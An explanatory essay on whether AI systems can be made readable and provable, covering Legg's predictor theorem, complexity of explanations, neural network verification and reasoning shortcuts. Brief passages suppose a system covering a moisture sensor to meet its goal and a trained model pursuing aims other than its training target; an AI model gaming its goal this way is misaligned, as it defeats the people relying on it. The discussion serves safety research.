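In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit on how short a powerful predictor can be. The paper deals with infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… has low complexity because a very short program can generate it. A sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages, which is the same for every sequence.

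A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

For any predictor p, it is possible to construct a sequence on which p is always wrong. Run p before it has seen anything, and take the opposite of its guess as the first bit. Run p on that bit, take the opposite of its new guess as the second bit, and carry on in the same way:

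x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

Suppose p first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw. The construction gives 101010…, and p guesses every bit wrong. A predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit can learn 101010…, but it guesses every bit of 111111… wrong.

The program that generates this contrary sequence needs only a copy of p and some fixed instructions for running p and flipping its guesses. If the instructions take c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p.

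Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n. It can't learn its own contrary sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. Therefore:

n < K(contrary sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

So K(p) is greater than n − c. For example, if n is a million bits and c is 1,000, the predictor must be longer than 999,000 bits. The argument also applies to predictors that give probabilities, because the construction can always pick the bit that the predictor rates less likely, so the predictor does no better than random guessing.

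Legg also showed that a predictor of about n bits is enough. The predictor stores one number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. To guess the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have output a bit at that position. It then picks one whose output matches the sequence so far and copies its next bit. Storing h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, or roughly 1,000,040 if n is a million.

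The result consists of a short program that a person could understand completely and a number a million bits long. Every part has an exact meaning, but reading it all would tell a person almost nothing about what the model will predict, so neither "readable" nor "opaque" describes it well.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences constructed to defeat them. People who discuss AI safety sometimes cite it as proof that a system must be as complex as a sequence to predict it, but Legg's own paper contains a counterexample. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros, after making about half a million mistakes. Weather isn't constructed to defeat forecasters, but a fraudster with a copy of a bank's detection software might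 run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

Another of Legg's results makes the theorem less relevant to real data. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute once n is large enough. At the 300th bit, this limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences that require long predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute, and it is hard to see how the world could produce them.

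But this short predictor works by running every short program for an astronomical number of steps, which no real system could do. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time. If a predictor is both short and fast, its contrary sequence is also simple and quick to generate, because the generator only has to run the predictor and flip one bit. So a predictor must be at least about n bits long, or take at least about t steps per guess, if it can learn every sequence that some program of up to n bits generates in up to t steps per bit. This version matters more for engineers than the original theorem, since they can't usually make a system shorter by letting it run that long. But it still applies only to predictors that can learn contrived sequences as well as natural ones.

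The theorem constrains a model's length but not its readability. A telephone directory is long, but anyone can use it. Legg goes further, concluding that highly complex theories of prediction will be very difficult, if not practically impossible, to analyse mathematically. That is plausible for a program with no internal order, but it doesn't follow from length alone.

Legg proved that in any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor, which would give the predictor a shorter description than any predictor with that ability can have. The result only rules out proving this very general ability, so it may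 still be possible to prove that the same predictor never issues a forbidden command. Engineers can often prove properties like that when they restrict how they build a program.

The theorem applies to every format, because K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses in any form. Neither a rule system nor a neural network can get below that limit. Switching to a structured model therefore can't remove complexity that a task requires. However, the theorem doesn't show that two models of equal length are equally hard to read.

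### Short learners and their products

Wyeth thinks someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but expects that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Transformers are already similar. The algorithm that trains them isn't very complicated, but the trained model that people use is highly complicated. The trained model is also a learner, since it can pick up new patterns from the text in its prompt, and Wyeth applies Legg's theorem to this second learner.

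The extra length comes mostly from the data. Anyone with the training program, the data and the random numbers used in training could in principle reproduce the trained model, so its complexity can't be much greater than that of all three combined. The training program is a tiny part of that total. Someone who reads it can find out how the model learned about tyres, but not what it learned.

Wyeth's comparison with noise comes from the theory of compression. A perfectly compressed file has no patterns left, because a compressor could use any remaining pattern to shorten it further. If understanding is a form of compression, a system that understood the world very deeply would look random.

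A model can't be both perfectly compressed and easy to read. A readable description is usually longer than the shortest one because it includes names, explanations and repetition. But engineers could choose to make a model longer, so this limit is a weaker argument against readable models than it seems. Today's networks are not perfectly compressed either, since engineers can often round their weights to a few bits each with little loss of performance.

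Making a program faster can also make it harder to understand. Wyeth cites Blum's speedup theorem, under which any program that solves certain problems can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter explained that the faster programs in the proof replace long calculations with a stored table of answers that no general procedure could produce.

Wyeth doubts that starting from a short algorithm makes a system any safer once it has turned into noise. Whether a system is safe depends on what it optimises for, and a simple training algorithm doesn't settle that. A language model's initial training has an exact target, giving a high probability to the next piece of text, but the trained model may end up pursuing something else. Wyeth suspects even the simplest algorithms that grow into intelligence would have this problem, but thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence could probably lead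 to much safer algorithms. One reply was that understanding an algorithm can rule out particular failures, but a safe system has to avoid all of them.

### Readable goals and an opaque world-model

People may not need to understand the part of a system that has to be large. Some people who replied to Byrnes suggested separating a system's knowledge of the world, which could stay opaque, from its goals and decision procedure, which people would have to understand. A system with far more knowledge than people have will inevitably contain things they can't follow, but a description of its goals could still be short.

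One commenter thought that Yudkowsky had hoped for a system in which one module would form beliefs from what the system senses, another would choose actions, and a known formula would score the results, so that researchers could prove theorems about the whole. Another commenter objected that such research assumed that a decision procedure can be separated from a world-model and is much shorter than the world-model. Large language models don't fit these assumptions, because training mixes knowledge and decision-making in a single network.

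Engineers could still build the two parts separately, but a goal has to refer to something in the world-model. In the renamed pavement model, the goal of keeping the pavement dry is just "V9 = no". But if the value of V9 comes from a moisture sensor, the system can achieve this goal by covering the sensor and leaving the pavement wet. And if the world-model has a billion unlabelled variables, engineers can't write the goal until they find the variables for the pavement and the water.

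The same difficulty applies to "human" or "kindness", where mistakes would matter more. One supporter of readable goals conceded that a world-model might not represent the things people care about, or might represent them slightly differently, and that even a slight difference could be fatal in a powerful system. He or she hoped to aim for corrigibility instead, meaning that the system would let people correct it, but thought this might be even harder to specify.

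A readable goal can also be useless for predicting behaviour if the AI has a strange belief. A commenter imagined an AI that wants only to make paperclips but believes it lives in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it performs a particular action. Someone who knew the goal but not the belief could not predict what the AI would do.

By contrast, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes that researchers interpret a trained system's world-model and throw away everything else, including any unwanted goals. They would then train a new decision procedure on the world-model, or perhaps write a general search procedure by hand, which the essay says would probably be fairly simple.

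Both proposals treat the decision procedure as the easier part, and both require people to work out what some variables in the world-model mean. If only the goals have to be readable, people need to do this for the variables that the goals mention, and check what could distort those variables. They might be a small fraction of a billion variables, so this could save a lot of work. But mistakes about these variables would do the most harm.

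### Whether training can find a readable equivalent

A critic of 1a3orn pointed out that successful interpretability research would turn a neural network into a more abstract, formal description, like the symbolic programs of early AI. If that is possible, a readable system with the same abilities exists, and it makes sense to wish engineers were building it directly. 1a3orn answered that a readable form of an algorithm can exist even if nobody could discover the algorithm in that form.

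*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward network built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, has an exactly equivalent decision tree. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs have positive inputs, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, so a tree can check the ReLUs and end in the right formula. For example, the tree for the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) first checks whether x is greater than 0, and outputs 0 if it isn't. If it is, the tree checks whether x is greater than 1, and outputs 2x − 1 if so and x if not.

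The tree for two units needs only three end points in this example. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of activity, and the tree can be enormous even if many of them are impossible. 1a3orn thought that for many substantial tasks, algorithms that learn trees directly would not find the equivalent tree in any practical amount of time.

Another participant accepted this about tree-learning algorithms but not about human programmers. Before neural networks took over, people wrote functions by hand to evaluate chess positions. These were essentially decision trees, and they worked reasonably well, although an algorithm that learned trees from scratch would probably never have found them. The participant expected that such methods would have kept improving with more work, but more slowly than neural networks. That slower progress would explain why developers who want the best performance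 stop writing these functions by hand.

Engineers could train a model in a form chosen to be readable. In *why not just train for interpretability*, published in November 2025, Wentworth argues that this fails when they have to guess the form. Random forests were popular in the 2000s, but Wentworth says they performed unimpressively by today's standards and had only occasional readable structure inside. Wentworth compares choosing a form in advance to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. If the map is wrong, a mapmaker who still doesn't look can only guess again.

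A researcher who trains sparse networks, in which most of the possible connections are missing, thought this was too pessimistic, because a guess about how the world is organised can be useful without being right in every detail. Limiting how many units are active at once is a crude guess of this kind, but it had already produced units that were easier to match to concepts. Limiting the connections as well had made some of the mechanisms simpler.

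A commenter estimated that useful levels of sparsity require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power in training. The researcher replied that the team had made little effort to be efficient and could probably narrow the gap a lot, but was unlikely to close it. The researcher thought a readable model 100 times behind the best ones would still be very valuable to study.

Another commenter had spent months designing a DNA model to be readable. Many of its neurons matched recognisable biological concepts, but not always the expected ones. The commenter had hoped to find one neuron for each of two 22-letter DNA patterns, but the model instead had a group of neurons that each responded to a single position within the patterns.

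## What can be proved about rules, trees and networks

A commenter replying to Byrnes drew on computer security, arguing that people get secure, complex artefacts by restricting how they build them rather than by building them arbitrarily and trying to secure them afterwards. In the commenter's view, someone who writes software in a suitable formal language can often prove its security quite easily, but would struggle to prove much at all about an unknown program downloaded as machine code. The commenter thought that methods which reliably produce harmless algorithms probably exist, but doubted that anyone could prove the safety of the 175 billion numbers that a training run produces.

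On this argument, a model's format can matter even if nobody can understand the whole model, because the format may allow proofs about what the model will do. For example, a program always stops if each of its loops runs a fixed number of times. For some programs without this restriction, there is no practical way to find out whether they stop.

The commenter's example was the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applied repeatedly, starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and a rule this simple could easily turn up inside a messy system. The commenter proposed building systems with methods that never produce such problems.

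Others thought the example was weaker than it looked. Mathematicians have proved that, for large enough n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers up to n reach 1. Computers have also confirmed the conjecture for every number up to 2⁷¹, which covers every starting value that fits in 64 bits. Whether a proof is feasible therefore depends on the property and the range of inputs, as well as on how the system was built. Writing the code oneself doesn't prevent mistakes either. Programmers regularly write web forms that let a visitor's text run as a database command, but such flaws are much easier to find or rule out in one's own code than in an unknown program.

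### Four questions about a decision

One way to compare formats is to use complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applies it to questions people might ask about a single decision, assuming that every input and output is yes or no.

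Suppose a lender's linear model gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for being an existing customer, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. A new customer with a job and savings scores 5, so the model approves the loan. The applicant could ask:

- What is the smallest change that would flip the decision? One input is enough, because without savings the score is 3.
- Does having a job guarantee approval, whatever the other inputs are? No, because a job is worth only 3 points.
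- What is the smallest set of inputs that does guarantee it? The job and the savings together.
- If we know only about the job, how many ways of filling in the other two inputs lead to approval? Three out of four.

A person can list all eight cases for a model with three yes/no inputs. With 50 inputs there are about 10¹⁵ cases, so even a computer needs a better method than listing them, and whether one exists depends on the model's format.

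A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check that quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. The class #P covers counting the solutions to NP problems. In the class Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a coNP problem. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class, and most researchers expect that no method solves them quickly in every case.

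The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues. Its second column covers both trees and a type of decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches can rejoin.

| Question | Tree or diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs fix the output, whatever the others are? | P | P | coNP-complete |
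| Is there a set of at most k inputs that fixes the output? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

To find the smallest change that flips a tree's output, a computer looks at every end point with the opposite output and counts how many answers on its path differ from the applicant's. The lowest count is the size of the smallest change. For a linear model, the computer ranks the inputs by how strongly they support the current output and flips them in that order until the output changes.

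Multilayer networks have no such shortcut, because they can compute any logical formula. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if a and b are both 1, and ReLU(1 − a) swaps 0 and 1. So any hard question about formulas can be rewritten as a question about a network. Under a further technical assumption, the smallest-change question is also harder for some deep networks than for shallower ones, such as networks with 36 layers compared with 6.

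*Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers how much of an input can change without changing the output, and finds that this is also easier to compute for decision diagrams and linear models than for multilayer networks. These theorems are the best formal support for the idea that format matters. They apply even if every variable has a random name.

However, these results describe the worst case. A network designed to imitate a difficult formula may be much harder to analyse than one trained to recognise road signs. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. The measure also doesn't rank trees against linear models, since counting is easier for trees, while finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output is easier for linear models.

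The theorems also measure difficulty relative to the size of the model. Suppose a model has to determine whether an odd number of 50 switches are on. A network can do this with about 50 units. A decision tree has to check all 50 switches on every path, so it needs 2⁵⁰ end points, and even a method that is fast for a tree of that size would take too long to be useful. A decision diagram needs only about 100 nodes, because after each switch it can merge all the paths with an odd number on so far, and all those with an even number. So a format that makes proofs easy helps only if it can also express the task compactly. Converting a network into the equivalent tree described earlier may not make proofs any faster, because the tree can be enormous.

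### Whole models and groups of models

Auditors often want to know how a model behaves in general, and this can change the ranking. Suppose the lender raises the threshold from 4 points to 5. Existing customers still get a point, but it never affects a decision, because anyone with a job and savings already has 5 points and nobody else can get above 4. An auditor who read the formula might wrongly conclude that the lender favours existing customers.

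When a linear model has many inputs, checking whether one of them ever affects the decision means searching for a combination of the others that falls just short of the threshold. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that finding the smallest set of inputs that determines all of a model's decisions is coNP-complete for both linear models and multilayer networks, so linear models lose their advantage on this question. For decision trees, the problem is in P. It is easier than finding the smallest set that fixes a single decision, because a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal explanations, while the model as a whole has only one.

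To improve accuracy, developers often combine the votes of many trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that combining trees removes most of their advantage. For a group of trees, the smallest-change question becomes NP-complete, and checking whether a given set of inputs determines the output becomes coNP-complete, just as for multilayer networks. Both problems remain hard even if every tree is tiny.

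Limiting the number of trees helps. Three trees with 100 end points each have at most a million combinations of end points, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred such trees could have 10²⁰⁰ combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if people will need explanations. Limiting the number of linear models doesn't help, because both questions are already hard for a group of two.

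Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite a proof that even for one decision tree, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to find a set of inputs, none of them unnecessary, that fixes the output of a single decision with a probability of, say, 95%. They prove that the corresponding problem for the whole model is in P for any model, including a neural network, as long as the probabilities come from a fixed set of examples. A computer can then run the model on those examples without looking inside it, but the guarantee covers only inputs like the ones in the set.

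### Exact answers from Bayesian networks

One advantage of Bayesian networks, according to Muehlhauser, is that a person can query them for the probability of X. The query has an exact meaning, but computing the answer may be impractical. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard.

To see why, take the formula "(A or B) and (not A or B)". Give A and B probability 0.5 each, add a variable for each bracket, and add a final variable that is true if both brackets are. The formula is true in two of the four cases, the ones where B is true, so the final variable has probability 0.5. The same construction works for a formula with hundreds of variables. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the final probability is above zero could therefore quickly tell whether any given formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete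 problem.

Here a deep network has an advantage, because calculating its output takes only one pass through its layers. Exact inference in a Bayesian network can also be quick if engineers restrict its shape so that only one route connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The three-variable pavement model meets this condition. Adding the season violates it, because the season affects the pavement through both the rain and the sprinkler, although inference is still quick in such a small model. A model is therefore not easy to analyse just because it is a Bayesian network, and the restrictions that make it easy also limit what it can represent.

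### Turning a network's policy into a tree

Engineers can train a neural network first and then extract a model that is easier to verify. The best-known early demonstration is *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which the program-synthesis researcher cited against Wentworth. The team started with networks that had learned by trial and error to play simple games or control simple machines. They recorded what a network did in many situations and trained a decision tree to imitate it. Then they ran the tree, recorded what the network would have done in the situations the tree got into, and trained a new tree on all the data. They repeated this up to 80 times, giving more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm.

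On the Atari game Pong, the resulting tree had 769 nodes and got the maximum score of 21, as the network had. The team then measured how far the state of the game could shift before the tree chose a different move. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For comparison, they trained a network on the same inputs as the tree and used Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

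The other trees were smaller:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | What the team proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | 31 | After a repair, the player never loses | under 5 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using approximate physics | 1.5 seconds |

The proof for simplified Pong covers games of any length. The tree divides the possible states into regions and makes one move in each, and within a region the ball and paddle follow linear equations. The team used a solver to search for a state in which the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and does not return there within 40 steps. If no such state exists, the ball keeps returning forever.

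On the first attempt, the solver found that when the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had scored perfectly in testing, so only the proof attempt revealed this fault. The team found the region where the tree made a bad move and added one node at the top of the tree to override it. The solver then confirmed that the player never loses. Advocates of structured models want people to be able to find a fault before use, understand it, correct it and prove that the correction worked, as the team did here.

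But this fault came from the conversion to a tree and wasn't in the original network, although the team couldn't rule out other faults in the network. The trees' task was also easier than playing from the screen. The Pong tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as seven numbers, which another program extracted from the images. The proofs depend on those numbers being right.

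Harder tasks required much larger trees. The tree needed 9,757 nodes to control the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal, and scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189. The team reported no proofs about this tree.

### How large a network current tools can verify

Verifiers for neural networks have improved a lot since Reluplex. Most of the best ones calculate limits on the values each layer can produce, and split the problem into cases if the limits are too loose. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x is between 0 and 2, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The first unit is between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so if we treat them separately, we know only that the output is between −1 and 2. But we can split the range of x at 1. Up to 1, the second unit is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. Above 1, both units are on and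 the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the property, but in a large network every split can double the number of cases.

Researchers in neural network verification hold an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved that the network had the specified property in 1,493 and found a counterexample in the other 1,082.

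One set of problems uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, about 13,000 weights and five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some checks took seconds, others took days and some never finished. In 2025, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

Much larger networks appear in the competition, but usually with narrow properties or few inputs:

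- The largest networks in the main track have up to 68 million weights, but only five inputs.
- Image classifiers in the main track have up to 7.4 million weights. The problems for the largest concern camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.
- An image classifier with 138 million weights is in the secondary track. Its inclusion shows that somebody proposed it as a challenge, not that any tool proved anything about it.
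- Two transformers for images have about 70,000 weights each. Their designers cut the number of layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

GPT-3 has more than two million times as many weights as those transformers. Most of the problems also concern small changes to particular inputs. One set requires a safety property to hold over a controller's whole range of states, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs.

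The tools also make mistakes sometimes. Under the strictest scoring, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from a tool that relies on sampling. Some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network when it runs on a computer.

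A controller also affects its own future inputs, so engineers need to verify it together with the machine it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) reports on a competition in which four tools tackled 12 such problems. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still calls the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deploying networks that choose actions, and says that larger and more expressive networks have made the problem worse.

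### The pedestrian the detector missed

Suppose a self-driving car has the rule "if pedestrian, then brake", and engineers prove that whenever the variable "pedestrian" is true, the car stops in time, at any speed it can reach. One night someone in a dark coat steps into the road, and the detector leaves the variable false, so the car doesn't brake. The proof is still correct, because it covers only cases in which the variable is true.

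The engineers would prefer to prove that the car stops whenever a person is in front of it. That proof would require a formal definition of which camera images contain a person, and they trained a detector because nobody could write one. Putting the braking rule in a structured format doesn't help, because the fault is in how the variable "pedestrian" is linked to actual people. Experiments are needed to measure how often such variables are wrong.

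Verifying the detector itself helps only to a limited degree. Engineers could prove that small changes to an image never change the detector's output, but if it misses the person in the original image, it would then also miss them in every slightly different one.

A similar set of problems in the competition covers language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights classifies it, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The tools try to prove that the small network classifies every point in a given region correctly. The proofs don't cover the language model, so the numbers it produces for a rephrased question may fall outside the region.

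Formal methods work best where people can state exactly what they want, as they can for division. According to MIRI's 2013 post, these methods are probably best known for verifying hardware, especially since a fault in how an Intel processor divided numbers cost the company $500 million. The same post quotes Fox's 1993 warning that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions and hazards of use. Real systems operate in environments that nobody can fully monitor or predict. Research programmes that seek quantitative safety guarantees for whole AI systems therefore need a good model of the world as well as a proof.

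### Proofs written by AI

A lack of time or money used to be another obstacle to verification. In 1995, Bowen and Hinchey, whom MIRI's post also quotes, wrote that it often made verification impractical. Even in a project often cited as a major success, engineers had applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

As of 2026, AI systems that write machine-checked proofs have made it much easier to verify mathematics and software. Every step of such a proof is written in a formal language, and a relatively small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. People only have to trust the checker and understand the statement it has confirmed. They don't have to trust or understand whoever wrote the proof, so an AI system can write it even if nobody knows how that system works.

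AI strengthens the argument for restricting how systems are built so that they can be verified. An AI system can write a braking controller in a language designed for verification, along with a proof that the controller meets its specification. If the proof fails, the AI can rewrite the controller and try again. Engineers once needed a strong reason to do this work, but now they can verify more of a system.

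In the discussion of Byrnes's question, one participant described an early plan to make AI safe by proving that a system would keep its original goals while it improved itself. Another thought this was never going to work without AI strong enough to speed up the research considerably, but that such AI now existed or nearly did. They added that people might need to prove something somewhat different.

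Deciding what to prove is still difficult. If an engineer writes "stop within 50 metres" but the car's sensors detect obstacles only 30 metres ahead, proving that the car meets this specification won't prevent a crash. An AI system can suggest specifications and look for cases they leave out, but someone has to judge whether they match what people want.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the difficulty with large networks either. Many of the properties that engineers want to verify are coNP-complete for general networks. One bad input is enough to show that a network violates such a property, but unless NP and coNP turn out to be the same class, some true properties of this kind have no short proof. A better prover can find short proofs that people and older tools missed, but only where they exist. Engineers can reduce this risk by training networks to be easier to verify, as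 some entrants in the 2025 competition did.

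## Experiments on whether named concepts mean what their names say

When a neural network sets a variable, such as "pedestrian" in the braking proof, researchers can test whether the variable matches its name. The most direct tests use neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a learned detector with logical rules that people wrote. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how such a predictor works:

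1. A neural network turns an image into probabilities for a list of named concepts. For a dashcam picture, it might output 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian".
2. A fixed rule turns the concepts into an answer. Suppose the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. If the system treats the two concepts as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so it answers "stop" with probability 0.92.
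3. During training, an algorithm compares this answer with the correct one and adjusts the network's weights. The rule stays the same.

In several designs the answer can never break the rule, which is an advantage over a plain network. But labelling concepts is expensive, so the training data usually pair images only with correct answers. The network therefore learns to output whatever concept values make the rule give the right answer, and nothing in training refers to the concepts' names, much as Wentworth argued.

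### Right answers from wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still gives the right final answers in training. For example, suppose a predictor looks at two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and computes their exclusive-or, giving 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. If its network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, its final answers are still right, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

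| Digits in the image | Digits the network reports | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the answers are right even though every concept is wrong. These are all the possible inputs, so collecting more images with correct answers would not expose the mistake.

If the network processes both digits together, it can map each of the four inputs to any of four pairs, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. For each input, two of the four pairs give the right answer, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings are always right, and 15 of these are shortcuts. If the same network has to process each digit separately, the only shortcut left is the swap in the table.

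The driving rule has the same weakness. The car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so a network can label both as red lights and the car will still stop every time it should. Engineers might then put the network in an ambulance and add a rule that, in an emergency, the vehicle may go as long as there are no pedestrians. When a person is crossing, the network outputs a red light but no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on, even though the new rule is correct and anyone can read it.

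Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate answers under familiar conditions. Shortcuts become a problem when people reuse the concepts with another rule or rely on the system's explanations. For example, if the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system's explanation would be that the light was red.

### The rsbench experiments

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks on which shortcuts are possible, and tested five types of model on three of them. In the addition task, a model sees two handwritten digits and gives their sum, but in each training pair the digits are either both even or both odd. In the pattern task, a model decides whether two images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern, for example whether all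 the shapes in each image have different colours. In the driving task, a model sees computer-generated traffic scenes and decides which actions are allowed, based on about 20 concepts such as traffic lights and pedestrians.

Two of the five models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, were neuro-symbolic. DeepProbLog calculates with probabilities, as in the example above, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. A third model, a concept bottleneck, predicts named concepts but learns how to turn them into an answer. Without any concept labels it would be no different from an ordinary network, so the team gave it labels for a few concepts. The other two were a plain neural network and one based on CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lower when a model misses cases or raises false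 alarms.

| Model | Addition: answers | Addition: concepts | Patterns: answers | Patterns: concepts | Driving: answers | Driving: concepts | Driving: answers under a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
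| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

On addition problems, DeepProbLog almost always gave the right sum, but it identified the digits no better than guessing and used only about half of the ten digits. Checking only its rule and its answers would not have revealed the problem.

The last column shows how the models scored outside their training conditions. The concepts are the same, but the vehicle may now cross red lights in an emergency. Every model did worse. The plain network's score fell by 0.46, compared with 0.18 for DeepProbLog and 0.10 for Logic Tensor Networks, which suggests that explicit rules can help. But the CLIP-based model lost only 0.09 and had the best score, so explicit rules weren't necessary.

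The comparison of concepts is less reliable for the plain and CLIP-based networks. Neither outputs named concepts, so the team had to extract them with a separate method, which can introduce noise. They also chose tasks that allow shortcuts, so the scores show how bad the problem can get but not how common it is. Marconato and colleagues list many other cases from published research, but say it is hard to judge how often the problem occurs in real applications.

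Engineers can sometimes find out before training whether a task allows shortcuts. Each possible shortcut is a mapping from true concepts to reported ones. The countrss program in rsbench counts the mappings that give the right answer on every training example. It expresses this condition as a logical formula and uses existing software to count the solutions.

In exclusive-or with three digits, the answer is 1 if an odd number of the digits are 1. With every combination in the training data, countrss finds 24 mappings, including the intended one. There are 24 because there are six ways to reorder three digits and four ways to swap 0 and 1 in an even number of positions. With only one training example, the total rises to 192. For the rule "all three digits are 1", the total is 6 with every combination in the training data. With only one example, it rises to 48 if that example's answer is yes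 and to 336 if it is no.

The program makes assumptions that real data may not meet, such as that the image always determines its concepts. The program works on every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images.

### Ruling shortcuts out

The number of shortcuts in a task is:

(number of mappings α such that rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every combination of true concepts g in the training data) − 1

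The 1 stands for the intended mapping, which leaves every concept as it is. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem that if this count is zero, any predictor that fits the answers perfectly on unlimited data also learns the right concepts. The theorem assumes that images determine concepts and that concepts determine answers. It also requires that a predictor give a less confident answer when it divides probability between concepts that lead to different answers, as DeepProbLog does.

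Engineers can reduce the count by changing any part of the formula, but the rule has the most direct effect. If the answer is 2A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each answer identifies the values of both concepts. If the answer is "A or B", three combinations give the same answer, and the network can confuse them.

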